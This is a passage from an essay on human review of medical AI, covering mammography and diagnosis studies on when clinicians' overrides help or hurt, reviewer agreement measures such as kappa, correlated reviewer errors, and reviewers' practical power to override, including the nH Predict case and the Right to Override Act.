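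The choice of w can reverse a study's conclusion. In *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand (2024) had three Swedish radiologists read the mammograms of 758 women, half of whom developed cancer within two years. Two readers assessed each examination, and a consensus discussion settled whether to recall the woman. The radiologists did this first without AI and then, at least six weeks later, with a commercial AI's scores and markings on the screen.

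| Who decided | Cancers missed | False alarms | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologists alone | 72 | 124 | 196 |
| Radiologists with AI | 95 | 53 | 148 |
| AI alone | 118 | 15 | 133 |

The AI alone made the fewest errors in total, and the radiologists alone made the most. The order reverses if a missed cancer counts as much as four false alarms. With the AI's help, the radiologists avoided 71 false alarms but found 23 fewer cancers, because they missed 39 that they had found without it and found only 16 that they had missed.

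These numbers don't carry over to ordinary screening, where far fewer women have cancer and false alarms make up a larger share of the total. Al-Bazzaz and colleagues think the many cancers in the study also made the readers more suspicious. The AI's threshold came from ordinary screening and moved the readers back towards the AI's balance between misses and false alarms. So the AI changed both the number and the kind of errors the radiologists made, and a single accuracy figure would not have shown the change in kind.

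### The 93 overruled cancers in the NHS arbitration study

The most detailed evidence on overrides comes from the NHS Breast Screening Programme. *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* (Warren, Venton and colleagues, 2026) used past mammograms from 50,000 women at two London centres to test what would have happened if Google's AI had replaced the second of the two human readers. Some cases then go to arbitration, a further review that settles whether to recall the woman. One centre sends a case there only when the readers disagree, while the other sends every case that either reader wants to recall. The researchers excluded 4,398 women, nearly all because the AI could not process their images, for example when they had breast implants.

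Twenty-two readers then carried out 8,732 arbitrations in pairs, 5,283 on cases where the AI had been the second reader and 3,449 on cases read by two humans. Each pair looked at the new mammogram and any earlier one before seeing the first reader's opinion and the AI's boxes. The researchers knew from follow-up which women were diagnosed with cancer within 39 months. Their count included interval cancers, found through symptoms between screening rounds, and cancers found only at the next round three years later.

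Overall, the AI did as well as the second human reader. Sensitivity after arbitration was 49.2% with the AI and 48.0% with two humans, and specificity (the share of healthy women correctly not recalled) was 96.8% compared with 96.5%. The sensitivities look low because they include all the later cancers. The result met the study's non-inferiority test, which allowed the AI arm to be up to five percentage points worse. The confidence interval for sensitivity makes a loss of more than about 0.7 points unlikely. Screening reads fell by 46%. Arbitrations rose by 53%, but Warren and colleagues estimate that total reading time would still fall by about 40%.

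Arbitration removed 2,307 of the AI's 3,124 false recalls, a catch rate of 74%. The pairs also overruled 93 correct recalls. Thirteen of these were cancers that the original screening had found, 28 were interval cancers and 52 were cancers from the next round. About 96% of the overrides were right, far above the 50% that the simple formula requires. The overrides did more good than harm if missing one cancer is less than about 25 times as bad as one false recall.

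The 96% does not show how much the results differed between screen-detected cancers and those that surfaced later. The AI had marked something suspicious in about 94% of the women with screen-detected cancers and about 28% of those with later cancers. Those figures imply that the pairs overruled roughly 4% of its correct recalls for screen-detected cancers but about three-quarters for later ones, almost the same rate at which they overruled its false recalls. For the cancers that the original screening had missed, the pairs apparently could hardly tell the AI's correct recalls from its false ones. The comparison is slightly biased against the AI, because a screen-detected cancer is by definition one that human readers had already recognised.

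Arbitration removed most of the AI's potential for earlier detection in the programme. Before arbitration, either the first reader or the AI had flagged about a third of the cancers diagnosed later, compared with about one in seven when both readers were human. After arbitration, the shares fell to about 8% with the AI and about 6% with two human readers.

The readers' mistakes are partly excusable because the AI had often marked the wrong place. Experts had recorded the cancer's location for 84 of the 93 women, and in 36 of these the AI had marked somewhere else. A pair of readers who dismissed the recall because they saw harmless tissue in the marked area had judged that area correctly. The recall could still have helped the woman, but further tests might have concentrated on the wrong spot. In another 20 women the AI had marked the cancer along with other areas, and in four it had marked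 one cancer but missed a second. The clearest wrong overrides are the remaining 24, where the AI had marked the cancer and nothing else.

Earlier mammograms probably contributed as well. Three-quarters of the 93 women had one, compared with about half of all the women who went to arbitration in the AI arm. Radiologists tend to be reassured by a shadow that looked the same three years ago, and the readers knew that this AI did not use earlier images. In a survey after the study, 12 of 21 readers said the AI was unreliable in cases with earlier images. Discounting the AI for this reason is generally sensible, but it evidently misled the readers in some of these cases. Only one of the 22 readers had used AI before, so reviewers with more experience of the tool might decide differently. Google Research is among the paper's affiliations.

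### Right advice that clinicians leave unused

Clinicians can follow AI too readily (automation bias), but in many experiments they have also given correct advice too little weight. An early and influential example is a 2023 radiology experiment by Agarwal and colleagues. According to *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026), access to AI predictions did not improve the radiologists' average performance because they gave the AI too little weight and treated its signal as independent of their own.

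The second mistake is to treat the AI as a separate source of evidence. When a radiologist suspects pneumonia and the AI predicts it, both may have responded to the same shadow on the same X-ray. Their agreement is then weaker evidence than agreement between an X-ray and a blood test. A radiologist who overlooks this becomes too confident when the AI agrees. One who also gives the AI too little weight will stick with a wrong first impression when it disagrees.

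Later work with newer AI shows a similar loss. In *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology*, 97 participants, most of them kidney specialists, diagnosed difficult written cases. Those with feedback from GPT-5 got 57.5% of the diagnoses right, compared with 37.2% without it. GPT-5 alone got 77.1% right. Participants rarely changed a right diagnosis to a wrong one after the feedback, so most of the gap between those with feedback and GPT-5 alone probably came from wrong diagnoses that they did not correct. The physicians in *RareLens* (2026), a study of rare diseases, also improved substantially with AI but did worse than the model alone.

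In *First, do NOHARM* (2025), a randomised study of medical consultations, physicians who used the AI exchanged an average of only 1.8 messages with it. The AI made many appropriate recommendations that they left out of their answers. If they had added all of its recommendations, they would have scored higher than they did and higher than the AI, so they evidently knew things that the AI had missed.

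In *Beyond "AI Helps Humans"*, Khosravi and Huo (2026) reanalysed 8,723 readings from reader studies of chest X-rays and melanoma in six settings. They scored the stated probability of disease, giving the most credit for confident right answers and the least for confident wrong ones. In all six settings, clinicians with AI scored better than clinicians alone but worse than the AI alone. Using AI closed 14% to 43% of the gap between unaided clinicians and the AI on chest X-rays. It closed about 80% of the gap for melanoma, or about 68% when the AI explained its answer.

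The chest X-ray gains were small, and were not clearly different from zero in the two settings where the readers knew the patient's history. Some clinicians also saw the same case more than once, which may have influenced their later answers. Still, if the scores are right, a hospital that tested only whether AI improved its clinicians' performance would have concluded in every setting that the combination was worth keeping, even though the AI alone scored higher.

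### Clinician and AI together against either alone

Meta-analyses, which pool the results of many experiments, show the same pattern. They usually report Hedges' g, the difference between two groups measured in standard deviations. If g is 0.20, the average member of the better group outscores about 58% of the other group.

*The Effect of LLM Assistance on Diagnostic Accuracy* (Tretow, Schwebel and colleagues, 2025) pooled 15 studies, with 498 physicians and 7,274 case evaluations, to compare physicians who used language models for diagnosis with those who did not. Physicians who used the models were more accurate. The improvement was statistically clear but small, and it varied substantially between studies.

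The newest and largest synthesis covers generative AI in many fields, including medicine. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to find papers, read them and extract 1,955 effect sizes from 420 of them. People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.53). But in the experiments that also tested the AI alone, people with AI did worse than the better of the two alone (g = −0.35). Only 171 of the effect sizes allow this second comparison.

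An earlier meta-analysis by the same three researchers, *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), covered mostly older kinds of AI and reached similar results, with a gain of 0.64 over people alone and a loss of 0.23 against whichever of the two did better alone. These averages combine opposite results. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* reports that when people were better than the AI, the combination beat both (g = 0.46), but when the AI was better, adding a person made the result worse than the AI's own (g = −0.54). This roughly fits the break-even table, because when an AI makes few errors, the reviewer has few to correct and many right predictions that could be wrongly overruled.

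*Human-AI teaming in healthcare* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) analysed 52 studies and found that AI can improve clinicians' performance, but that clinicians and AI together rarely achieve "full complementarity".

These averages do not settle whether review reduces errors. In many of the experiments, people could consult an AI while doing a task, whereas a reviewer has to approve or reject a finished prediction. The comparison with the better partner is also demanding, because the higher score in a small experiment is often partly luck and so tends to overstate that partner's true ability. Results varied widely between experiments, and Vaccaro and colleagues checked only 30 papers by hand at each stage of their automated process. I trust the direction of the result, which has appeared in two largely separate sets of studies, more than its exact size.

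The bioethicist Ezekiel Emanuel and three co-authors go further in an August 2026 *JAMA* essay, *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?* They argue that once an AI is consistently better than physicians, a physician assigned to correct its errors will probably make care worse, and that AI may soon do better alone in some tasks. According to Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026), they partly blame algorithm aversion, people's tendency to reject advice from software even after hearing that it is more accurate. About three-quarters of studies on algorithm aversion found this tendency, and it was strongest among highly trained experts. Two of the co-authors have a financial interest in the question. Neal Khosla runs the AI health company Curai Health, and Vinod Khosla has invested in it and in OpenAI.

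### Rare and severe errors that an average can hide

The American Medical Association rejects this conclusion. Its chief executive, John Whyte, told reporters that "physicians have to be in the loop", according to Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026). A more specific objection is that averages count a trivial error and a fatal one equally, so an AI could have the better average and still make a few terrible mistakes that any doctor would notice.

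The formula can account for this with a factor s, the average harm of an error the reviewer catches divided by the average harm of an error the reviewer adds. Review reduces total harm when e × c × s exceeds (1 − e) × f. In the opening example, review raised the error rate from 5% to 5.35%, but it would still reduce harm if the caught errors were on average more than 1.14 times as harmful as the added ones. If the AI erred only 1% of the time, the errors the same reviewer caught would have to be about six times as harmful.

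There is good evidence that people and AI fail on different cases. ScienceBlog's *Human-AI Teams Make Better Medical Diagnoses* describes a study in which groups of AI models outperformed 85% of individual diagnosticians. But in many cases where the AI failed completely, humans knew the right diagnosis and often ranked it first. The task is also easier for AI alone in experiments than it would be in a clinic. In the NHS study, the AI did not have to assess the 8.7% of women whose images it could not process.

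It is less clear that reviewers catch the worst errors in particular. In Al-Bazzaz and colleagues' study, radiologists found 15 fewer small invasive cancers when they used AI, but only six fewer that were larger than 15 mm. However, most of the doctors who reviewed AI-drafted messages missed the child's ketoacidosis, so severe errors are not always easy to notice.

Most of the experiments are too small to show whether review reduces errors overall. If an AI makes a catastrophic error once in 10,000 predictions, even the 8,723 readings that Khosravi and Huo analysed would contain fewer than one on average. In *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD*, Ranji objects that much of the *JAMA* essay's evidence comes from simulated patients and measures steps such as choosing a test or naming a diagnosis, rather than whether patients do better. The AI in the Kenyan trial, for example, improved documentation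 but not outcomes. Ranji asks for comparisons in real care that measure outcomes, safety and unintended harm.

When catastrophic errors are rare, reviewers also overrule many right predictions for each catastrophe they catch. To catch an error that occurs once in 10,000 predictions, a reviewer must check all 10,000, and with a wrong-override rate of 0.5% will reject about 50 right ones. If the reviewer has a 50% chance of catching the error, it must be about 100 times as harmful as a typical wrong override for that catch alone to justify the review. This is plausible if the error would cause a death and the wrong overrides lead to unnecessary scans, but much less plausible if the wrong overrides are themselves missed cancers.

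## Do reviewers agree with one another, and what does agreement show?

Every catch rate and wrong-override rate depends on someone deciding which AI predictions were wrong. For many cancers, a biopsy or later follow-up settles this. For a drafted reply or a borderline tissue sample, the reference standard (the result taken as the truth) is usually another clinician's opinion, and a different clinician might have given a different one. If competent reviewers disagree about a case, one can count an override as a caught error while another counts it as a wrong override.

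In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026), two clinicians judged whether AI answers were appropriate or overconfident. Four AI models had unanimously rated 31 of the answers appropriate. The stricter clinician agreed on 74% of these and the more lenient on 84%. When the models disagreed, the stricter clinician accepted at most a third of the answers and the more lenient between half and two-thirds. The AI's error rate therefore depended partly on which clinician did the scoring.

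### Kappa, and why 94% agreement can be poor

Researchers often report inter-reviewer agreement as kappa, which corrects for the agreement that two reviewers would reach by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Observed agreement is the share of cases on which both reviewers give the same judgement. Expected agreement is the share on which they would agree if each flagged cases at their usual rate but at random. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means the reviewers agree no more often than expected by chance.

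Suppose two reviewers check 100 AI-written summaries for serious errors. Each flags five, and two of these are the same.

| | B flags | B does not flag | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A flags | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| A does not flag | 3 | 92 | 95 |
| Total | 5 | 95 | 100 |

The reviewers both flag 2 of the 100 summaries and both leave 92 unflagged, so observed agreement is 94%. If each flagged 5% of summaries at random, both would flag a given summary 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25% of the time, and neither would flag it 0.95 × 0.95 = 90.25% of the time. Expected agreement is therefore 90.5%, and kappa is (0.94 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905), or about 0.37.

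The 94% agreement is high mainly because neither reviewer flagged anything in 92 of the 100 summaries. Of the eight summaries that at least one of them flagged, they agreed on only two. A third reviewer who flagged nothing, without opening a single summary, would agree with A on 95 of 100, which is more than B did. That reviewer's kappa would be zero, which shows that the agreement is no better than chance.

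Real reviews can look much like this example. In *CARE* (2026), clinicians marked sentences in AI summaries that the source did not support. In one set of 228 sentences, one clinician marked 12 and another marked six; four sentences were marked by both. Their raw agreement was about 96% and their kappa was 0.42.

Kappa can mislead too, because it depends on how common the finding is. If A and B had each flagged 50 summaries and still agreed on 94, their kappa would have been 0.88. *The Validity Gap in Health AI Evaluation* (2026) reports an extreme case, in which two physicians rated the labels that an AI had attached to 80 health queries and found nearly all of them reasonable. They gave identical scores 83% to 87% of the time, yet kappa was between 0.00 and 0.18 because, with so few bad labels, a small number of differing scores was enough to push it towards zero. It is safest to publish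 all four counts, as in the table above, so that readers can see how many cases the result is based on.

Several variants of kappa appear below. Fleiss' kappa handles more than two reviewers, weighted kappa counts near misses as partial agreement, and Krippendorff's alpha allows the number of reviewers to vary by case.

### Agreement on biopsies, scans and AI-written text

Pathologists often supply the reference standard against which other people's diagnoses are judged, but they disagree about borderline tissue. In *Diagnostic Concordance Among Pathologists Interpreting Breast Biopsy Specimens*, Elmore, Longton and colleagues (2015) had 115 US pathologists each diagnose 60 biopsies from a set of 240. Their diagnoses matched the reference standard, a consensus of three experts, in 75.3% of 6,900 readings. Agreement with the standard was 96% for invasive cancer but 48% for atypia, which means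 abnormal cells that are not cancer but raise a woman's risk of it. Of the 27 pathologists who read one atypia slide, 13 called it atypia, nine called it benign and five diagnosed ductal carcinoma in situ, cancer cells confined to the milk ducts.

Even the panel's three experts agreed unanimously on only 75% of cases when they first read the slides independently. Elmore and colleagues acknowledge that there is no evidence that the panel's diagnoses predict patients' outcomes better than those of the other pathologists. AHRQ PSNet's *Diagnostic concordance among pathologists interpreting breast biopsy specimens*, a summary from a US government agency, notes that the researchers deliberately chose difficult specimens, so the study may overstate the error rate in daily work.

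Mammography has a firmer reference standard, because women recalled after screening get further tests. *Screen-detected and interval breast cancer after concordant and discordant interpretations* (Martiniussen, Sagstad and colleagues, 2022) covers 487,118 women in the Norwegian screening programme, where two radiologists independently score every examination. Of the 3,024 cancers that screening detected, one of the two radiologists had scored 697 (23%) as negative. The study's counts imply that the radiologists agreed on whether there was anything suspicious in about 93% of all examinations, with a kappa of roughly 0.40 if both flagged equally often. This is close to the invented example above.

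Radiologists also disagree most about cases in the middle of a scale. In *Concurrent AI-human interaction in prostate cancer MRI interpretation*, six radiologists scored the likelihood of prostate cancer in five categories. Without AI, their agreement (Fleiss' kappa) was 0.735 for the most suspicious category and 0.186 for the middle one.

Reviewers can disagree about AI-written clinical text even when they can compare it with its source. In *Expert Evaluation and Consensus on GPT-4o Summaries of Clinical Letters*, Deschepper, Rogge and Colpaert (2026) asked 31 Belgian clinicians to check 30 AI summaries of discharge letters against the originals. The median kappa between pairs of clinicians was 0.36, with a range of 0.07 to 0.56. For hallucinations, meaning information not in the letter, Fleiss' kappa was 0.235. Agreement was lowest in the medication section, where mistakes can easily harm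 a patient.

Some of that disagreement was about how to interpret the task. One letter listed vitamin D on admission but not in the discharge medication, and the AI described the vitamin D as "unchanged". Some clinicians called this a hallucination and others accepted it. People also interpreted an instruction to show "temporary medication" differently. Clearer instructions could presumably raise agreement here without changing the clinicians' skill.

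How specific the question is also matters. In *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries*, a Dutch hospital study, reviewers' overall quality scores agreed closely (0.866 on Gwet's AC2, which is less affected than kappa when most answers fall in the same category). Reviewers can agree that a summary is good overall and still disagree about which line is wrong. A hospital that wants to count AI errors therefore needs to know how well reviewers agree on individual lines.

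Clinicians agree much more on blunt errors than on subtle ones. In *When Rubrics Fail* (2026), a panel of 12 clinicians and trainees judged whether errors planted in AI answers would change a patient's diagnosis or management. They agreed completely on wrong doses and thresholds, although there were only nine examples of each. They disagreed substantially on subtler edits.

*Beyond Majority Vote* (Cecil and Freedman, 2026) found something similar for chatbot answers to medical questions. Its first reviewers, a mix of medical professionals, students and AI researchers, agreed with one another about 85% of the time, but Krippendorff's alpha was only about 0.15. They unanimously saw an error in only six of the 1,741 passages containing factual claims. Agreement was not much higher for real care. Two raters who graded clinicians' errors for *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*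 (2025) reached kappas of 0.22 to 0.29, depending on the kind of error.

| Source | Task | Agreement | Reference standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elmore and colleagues | Breast biopsies | 75.3% match with the reference; atypia 48% | Consensus of three experts |
| Martiniussen and colleagues | Screening mammograms | One of two readers scored 23% of detected cancers negative | Tests after recall |
| *Concurrent AI-human interaction in prostate cancer MRI interpretation* | Prostate MRI, without AI | Kappa 0.584 overall; middle category 0.186 | None needed for this figure |
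| Deschepper and colleagues | AI summaries of discharge letters | Median kappa 0.36; hallucinations 0.235 | The original letter |
| Cecil and Freedman | Chatbot answers | Alpha about 0.15 | Later adjudication |
| *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* | Clinicians' errors in primary care | Kappa 0.22 to 0.29 | The raters' own judgement |

### Does AI bring reviewers closer to the truth or to the AI?

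Reviewers often agree more when they all see an AI's output, but agreement rises just as much when they copy the same mistake as when the AI leads them to the right answer. Ten reviewers who accept every AI prediction agree perfectly, with a kappa of 1, however inaccurate the AI is. To tell whether reviewers are agreeing on right answers or on the AI's mistakes, a study needs a reference standard that does not depend on the AI, and it needs to analyze the cases the AI got wrong separately.

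In *AI assistance for fetal ultrasound interpretation in a multi-reader study* (Morisset, Logé-Munerel and colleagues, 2026), thirteen US physicians looked for abnormalities in 750 ultrasound images, with and without AI. With AI, their agreement rose from 0.26 to 0.72 on Kendall's tau, a measure of how similarly readers rank cases. Much of this increase came from physicians getting more answers right, as judged by a majority of three experts. They found 88.5% of the abnormalities with AI and 54.2% without it, and they raised fewer false alarms with it. But they also repeated many of the AI's mistakes, going along with it in 70% of the cases where it missed an abnormality and 76% of those where it raised a false alarm. The paper lists the software's maker among its affiliations.

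Reviewers can agree more when they use an AI without simply copying it, and the best evidence for this comes from an AI that was less accurate than its users. Pauling, Laidlow-Singh and colleagues (2025), in *External validation of an artificial intelligence tool for fracture detection in children*, tested seven radiologists on X-rays of children with brittle bone disease. The AI alone was right on 74.8% of examinations and the radiologists alone on 83.4%. With the AI's help, the radiologists reached 90.7%, and agreement between them (kappa) rose from 0.52 to 0.74. They could not have improved this much by copying a less accurate AI. They mostly used it to drop their own false alarms. Part of the gain may come from reading the same images a second time, since the round with AI always came last.

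Agreement and overall accuracy both rose after the radiologists saw the AI's output, but they also adopted some of its weaknesses and found fewer individual fractures. The AI missed 80 of the 206 fractures, and the average radiologist missed about 47 after seeing its output, up from about 41 before.

In Bellahsen-Harrar, Lubrano and colleagues' *Exploring the risks of over-reliance on AI in diagnostic pathology* (2025), eight pathologists examined 115 throat biopsies. With AI, their agreement, measured by weighted kappa, rose from 0.616 to 0.736, and they identified invasive cancers more accurately. However, in 19 assisted readings both the AI and the pathologist missed a cancer. These misses came from six slides, four of which some pathologists had diagnosed correctly without AI. The software had reported low confidence on all six, but the less experienced pathologists apparently ignored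 this.

AI doesn't always make reviewers agree more. In *Improving pediatric hip fracture detection using deep learning*, agreement among five clinicians reading X-rays rose from a kappa of 0.49 to 0.61 with AI, but among the six radiologists in the prostate study it barely changed (0.584 without AI and 0.573 with it).

Other experiments show that whether the AI is right can have little effect on how often reviewers move towards its answer. In *Clinician Assessment of Laryngeal Disease with Auditory AI before Laryngoscopy* (2026), clinicians who initially disagreed with the AI switched to its answer in 39% of assessments when it was right and 30% when it was wrong. The difference was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. In 24 of the 102 assessments where the clinician was initially right and the AI was wrong, the clinician switched to the wrong answer.

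*Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026) found a similar pattern in treatment choices. When an AI listed options to consider, clinicians chose one of the listed plans more often, whether the advice was good (57.2% compared with 29.7% of unaided clinicians) or poor (17.8% compared with 1.8%). They still resisted most of the poor advice, but anyone who measured only how similar their choices had become would have counted both shifts as better agreement.

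### Two reviewers who see the same AI output

A second reviewer is useful because they may notice what the first one missed. This happens less often when the two tend to miss the same cases. Suppose each reviewer misses 20% of cancers. If their errors are independent, the pair misses 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of cancers. If they always miss the same cancers, the pair misses 20%, the same as one reviewer working alone.

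Reviewers who see the same AI output fall in between. Suppose the AI marks 800 of 1,000 cancers, and each of two reviewers misses 10% of the marked cancers and 60% of the unmarked ones. (The 60% is close to the share that radiologists missed after AI false negatives in the July 2026 mammography experiment.) Each reviewer then misses 80 marked and 120 unmarked cancers, still 200 in total. Even if the reviewers never speak to each other, they both miss the same 80 cancers, made up of 8 marked ones (1%) and 72 unmarked ones (36%).

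| Relation between the errors | Missed by each reviewer, per 1,000 cancers | Missed by both | First reviewer's misses that the second finds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 200 | 40 | 160 |
| Both see the same AI output | 200 | 80 | 120 |
| Fully shared | 200 | 200 | 0 |

Seeing the same AI output has doubled the number of cancers that both reviewers miss, although neither reviewer has become worse individually. A hospital that tested its reviewers one at a time would not detect this increase. In nine in ten of the joint misses, the AI had not marked the cancer, so judging its marks better would prevent few of them.

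Human readers' errors overlap without AI too. Of the 3,935 cancers in the Norwegian programme that were found at screening or surfaced within the next two years, both radiologists had scored 735 (19%) negative. Each radiologist scored roughly 29% negative, so if their errors had been independent, the two would have agreed on a negative score for only about 8%. Some of these cancers were probably invisible at the time, so extra readers would not have found them.

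AI can make people's errors less alike. He, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Tool and Trainer?*, had medical novices diagnose lung cancer from CT scans and calculated how accurate groups of three would be by majority vote. Without AI, the groups' accuracy was 70.5%, 5.1 percentage points lower than if their errors had been independent. With AI on the screen during the task, accuracy was 82.6% and the shortfall was 2.3 points. A likely explanation is that most beginners misread certain scans in the same way, and the AI got many of these right. The novices also rejected about two-thirds of the AI's wrong answers. Experienced clinicians make fewer beginners' mistakes, so the benefit may be smaller for them.

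An AI that reads separately may be a more independent check than a second person with the same training. *An Exploration of Discrepant Recalls Between AI and Human Readers* examined 26 cancers that either the AI or the human readers had missed. The cancers the AI missed had a median size of 9 mm, compared with 21 mm for those the humans missed. The two readings become less independent when the human sees the AI's marks before forming an opinion, so some programmes have people read without the marks first.

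### What a hospital should do with disputed cases

Disagreement between reviewers is evidence about the patient's risk. In the Norwegian programme, every examination that either radiologist finds suspicious goes to a consensus meeting. Women cleared at that meeting had 2.4 times the odds of a cancer appearing before the next screening round, compared with women whom both radiologists had scored negative. Their absolute risk was only about four in 1,000, so recalling all of them would cause many false alarms. Martiniussen and colleagues suggest personalised follow-up instead. At a minimum, hospitals should record disagreements and check what happened to the patients.

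Where an early decision matters, a panel can help, particularly if its members judge the case independently before discussing it. In one of Elmore and colleagues' cases, two of the three experts overlooked a tiny area of invasive cancer, so a simple majority vote would have missed it, but the panel confirmed it when it met. Panels are expensive, but reviewers have some idea of when they need one. The pathologists matched the reference standard in 63% of readings for which they wanted a second opinion and in 82% of the others.

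A panel's verdict isn't definitive either. Cecil and Freedman sent 834 disputed or suspect passages to both medical experts and professional fact-checkers, and the two groups reached opposite conclusions on about 27% of them. Who sits on a panel can therefore change the AI's measured error rate, so a hospital should keep the individual votes along with the result.

Follow-up is more objective, but it may measure something other than what the reviewers were judging. In *Diagnostic interobserver variability of atypia assessment in columnar cell lesions*, 13 British and Irish experts reviewed ten breast biopsies on which local groups had failed to agree. All ten women had benign tissue at the next procedure and a normal mammogram a year later. These results are reassuring about cancer, but they do not show whether the original samples contained atypia.

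Some tasks have no single right answer. In *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?* (2026), clinicians who answered the same patient messages differed considerably in what they included. If one reviewer adds advice to an AI draft and another sends it unchanged, neither has necessarily made a mistake. The hospital should record such a case as disputed rather than as "right" or "wrong".

An audit can report the catch rate as a range when assessors disagree about which AI predictions are wrong. Suppose it finds ten predictions that all assessors call wrong and ten more that they disagree on. If the reviewer corrected eight of the first ten and two of the second ten, the catch rate is 80% when only the undisputed errors count and 50% when all 20 do.

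## Can the reviewer overrule the AI in practice, and at what cost?

When we use catch rates and wrong-override rates to judge human review, we assume that a reviewer who thinks an AI prediction is wrong will act on that opinion. The reviewer needs permission to override, a control that stops the resulting action in time, and some confidence that using it will not lead to a disciplinary hearing or a lost lawsuit. Laws such as Article 26 of the AI Act and California's SB 1120 deal mostly with permission, but a reviewer can have formal permission to override and still find it slow or risky to do so.

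### A reject button that stops nothing

A doctor cannot overrule a prediction they never see. *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* (Bettelheim, 2026), an Axios news report, describes experts' concern about triage software that misjudges how ill a patient is without the attending doctor's knowledge. The doctor may have full authority over that patient's care, but the patient is in the waiting room with a low priority score that nobody has asked the doctor to review. The American Medical Association has raised a related problem, in which an AI recommends a plausible treatment based on incomplete laboratory results or an outdated diagnosis. The doctor sees the recommendation but may have no way to check the information behind it.

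The software may also act on a prediction before the doctor reviews it. Suppose a sepsis alarm orders a blood test and pages a nurse as soon as a patient's score passes a threshold. If clicking "disagree" only records the doctor's opinion and closes the window, the order stays in place and the nurse still draws the blood. A hospital can test for this before it switches the software on, by rejecting dummy predictions and checking whether the resulting orders, pages and letters stop.

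### The nurse who needed a doctor's approval

Nurses often have less power over software than doctors do. In June 2023 the Wall Street Journal reported on an oncology nurse at UC Davis Medical Center in California whose patient triggered a sepsis alert. She was confident the alert was wrong, because the patient had leukaemia, which can raise the white blood cell count as an infection does. Hospital rules required a blood test after such an alert. She could override the alert with a doctor's approval, but she said she would face discipline if she turned out to be wrong. She drew the blood, which exposed the patient to a risk of infection and added to the bill.

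This is one nurse's account, and she represented her union at the hospital, but the incentives she describes make sense. An unnecessary blood test has no consequences for the nurse, while a mistaken override could have serious ones, so even a nurse who is fairly sure of her judgement will usually do the test.

The hospital's rule has a reasonable purpose, since sepsis can kill within hours and a tired nurse might dismiss a true alarm. How well it serves patients depends largely on the alarm's accuracy. A legislative analysis published by CalMatters, a nonprofit Californian newsroom, cites a 2021 study of a sepsis tool that hundreds of American hospitals had installed. The tool missed two-thirds of sepsis cases and produced many false alerts. If most alerts are false, making them hard to dismiss mainly leads to unnecessary tests.

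Requiring a doctor's approval for an override is not unusual, and even people who wanted to strengthen nurses' position have accepted it. AB 858, a 2022 California bill vetoed by Governor Gavin Newsom, would have let hospital workers override health software and clinical guidelines in the patient's interest, but only with the approval of the patient's physician. It would also have banned retaliation against workers who asked for an override.

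### nH Predict and the one per cent target

The best-known example of pressure on reviewers comes from insurance. NaviHealth, a company owned by UnitedHealth Group, used an algorithm, nH Predict, to estimate how long older patients would need care in a nursing home or rehabilitation centre after leaving hospital. The patients had Medicare Advantage plans, the privately run version of Medicare. In November 2023 the health news outlet STAT reported that managers had told staff to keep patients' stays within 1% of the length the algorithm predicted, tightened from an earlier target of 3%. Former employees said staff who missed the target risked discipline or dismissal.

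For a predicted stay of 20 days, 1% is about five hours. No clinician can adjust a rehabilitation plan that finely, so a target applied to each patient would leave no room for judgement. A target applied to a worker's average would leave a little room, but the worker would have to shorten other patients' stays to offset every extra day given to a patient who recovered slowly.

UnitedHealth replied that nH Predict was a guide to the care a patient might need and did not make coverage decisions. The company said it based coverage on Medicare's criteria and the terms of the member's plan. This reply and STAT's report could both be accurate. Employees can make every decision while their employer evaluates them on how closely those decisions match the software, and the employer would still comply with a rule that only requires a human decision.

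The families of two patients who had died sued UnitedHealth in federal court in Minnesota the same month, alleging that more than 90% of the denials patients appealed were reversed. That figure is not the algorithm's error rate, because very few patients appeal and those who do probably have stronger cases than average. In February 2025 the judge dismissed several claims but let the families pursue their claim that UnitedHealth had broken its contract with members, whose plan documents promised decisions by clinical staff. The class action was still proceeding in April 2026, according to the legislative analysis published by CalMatters.

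### The Right to Override Act, clause by clause

A federal bill, the U.S. Senate's *Right to Override Act* (2025), would address both the nurse's situation and the insurer's. Senators Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal introduced it as S. 2997 on 9 October 2025, and it went to the Senate's health and labour committee. The bill will lapse unless Congress passes it before the current term ends in early January 2027.

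The bill defines an override as a decision contrary to the output of a clinical decision support system. Such systems include software built on clinical guidelines as well as software that learns from data. The bill applies to anyone with a health care licence who works for a hospital, clinic or health plan, including doctors who only have admitting privileges there. It also explicitly applies to people who decide on prior authorisation and coverage for an insurer.

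| Section | What it would do |
|---|---|
| 101(a)(1) | Employers must adopt a policy under which AI output does not replace a professional's independent judgement, professionals can override it "in a timely manner" and can give feedback on it, and nobody shares override data that identify individuals |
| 101(a)(2)–(3) | Employers must tell staff where they use AI and that staff can override it, and train them in when and how to do so, how developers build the system and where it may be biased |
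| 101(a)(4)–(5) | A committee with at least as many non-managers as managers, including union representatives, meets at least quarterly, and the employer must review its findings |
| 102 | The federal health department investigates complaints about these policies and can impose fines |
| 201 | Employers may not punish a professional for an override that follows section 101 |
| 202 | Employers may not retaliate against people who complain, testify or discuss a possible violation with a colleague |
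| 203 | The Department of Labor can fine employers up to $76,987 per violation, or $769,870 for repeat violations |

The definition of punishment includes dismissal and demotion, but also a heavier work schedule, a missed promotion, a poor performance review and the loss of admitting privileges. Under the U.S. Senate's *Right to Override Act*, professionals could also themselves sue the employer. A court could award up to three times their actual losses, or statutory damages of $5,000 to $20,000 for each punished override, and could order temporary reinstatement while the case continues. Reinstatement may matter most to a nurse who cannot go two years without wages.

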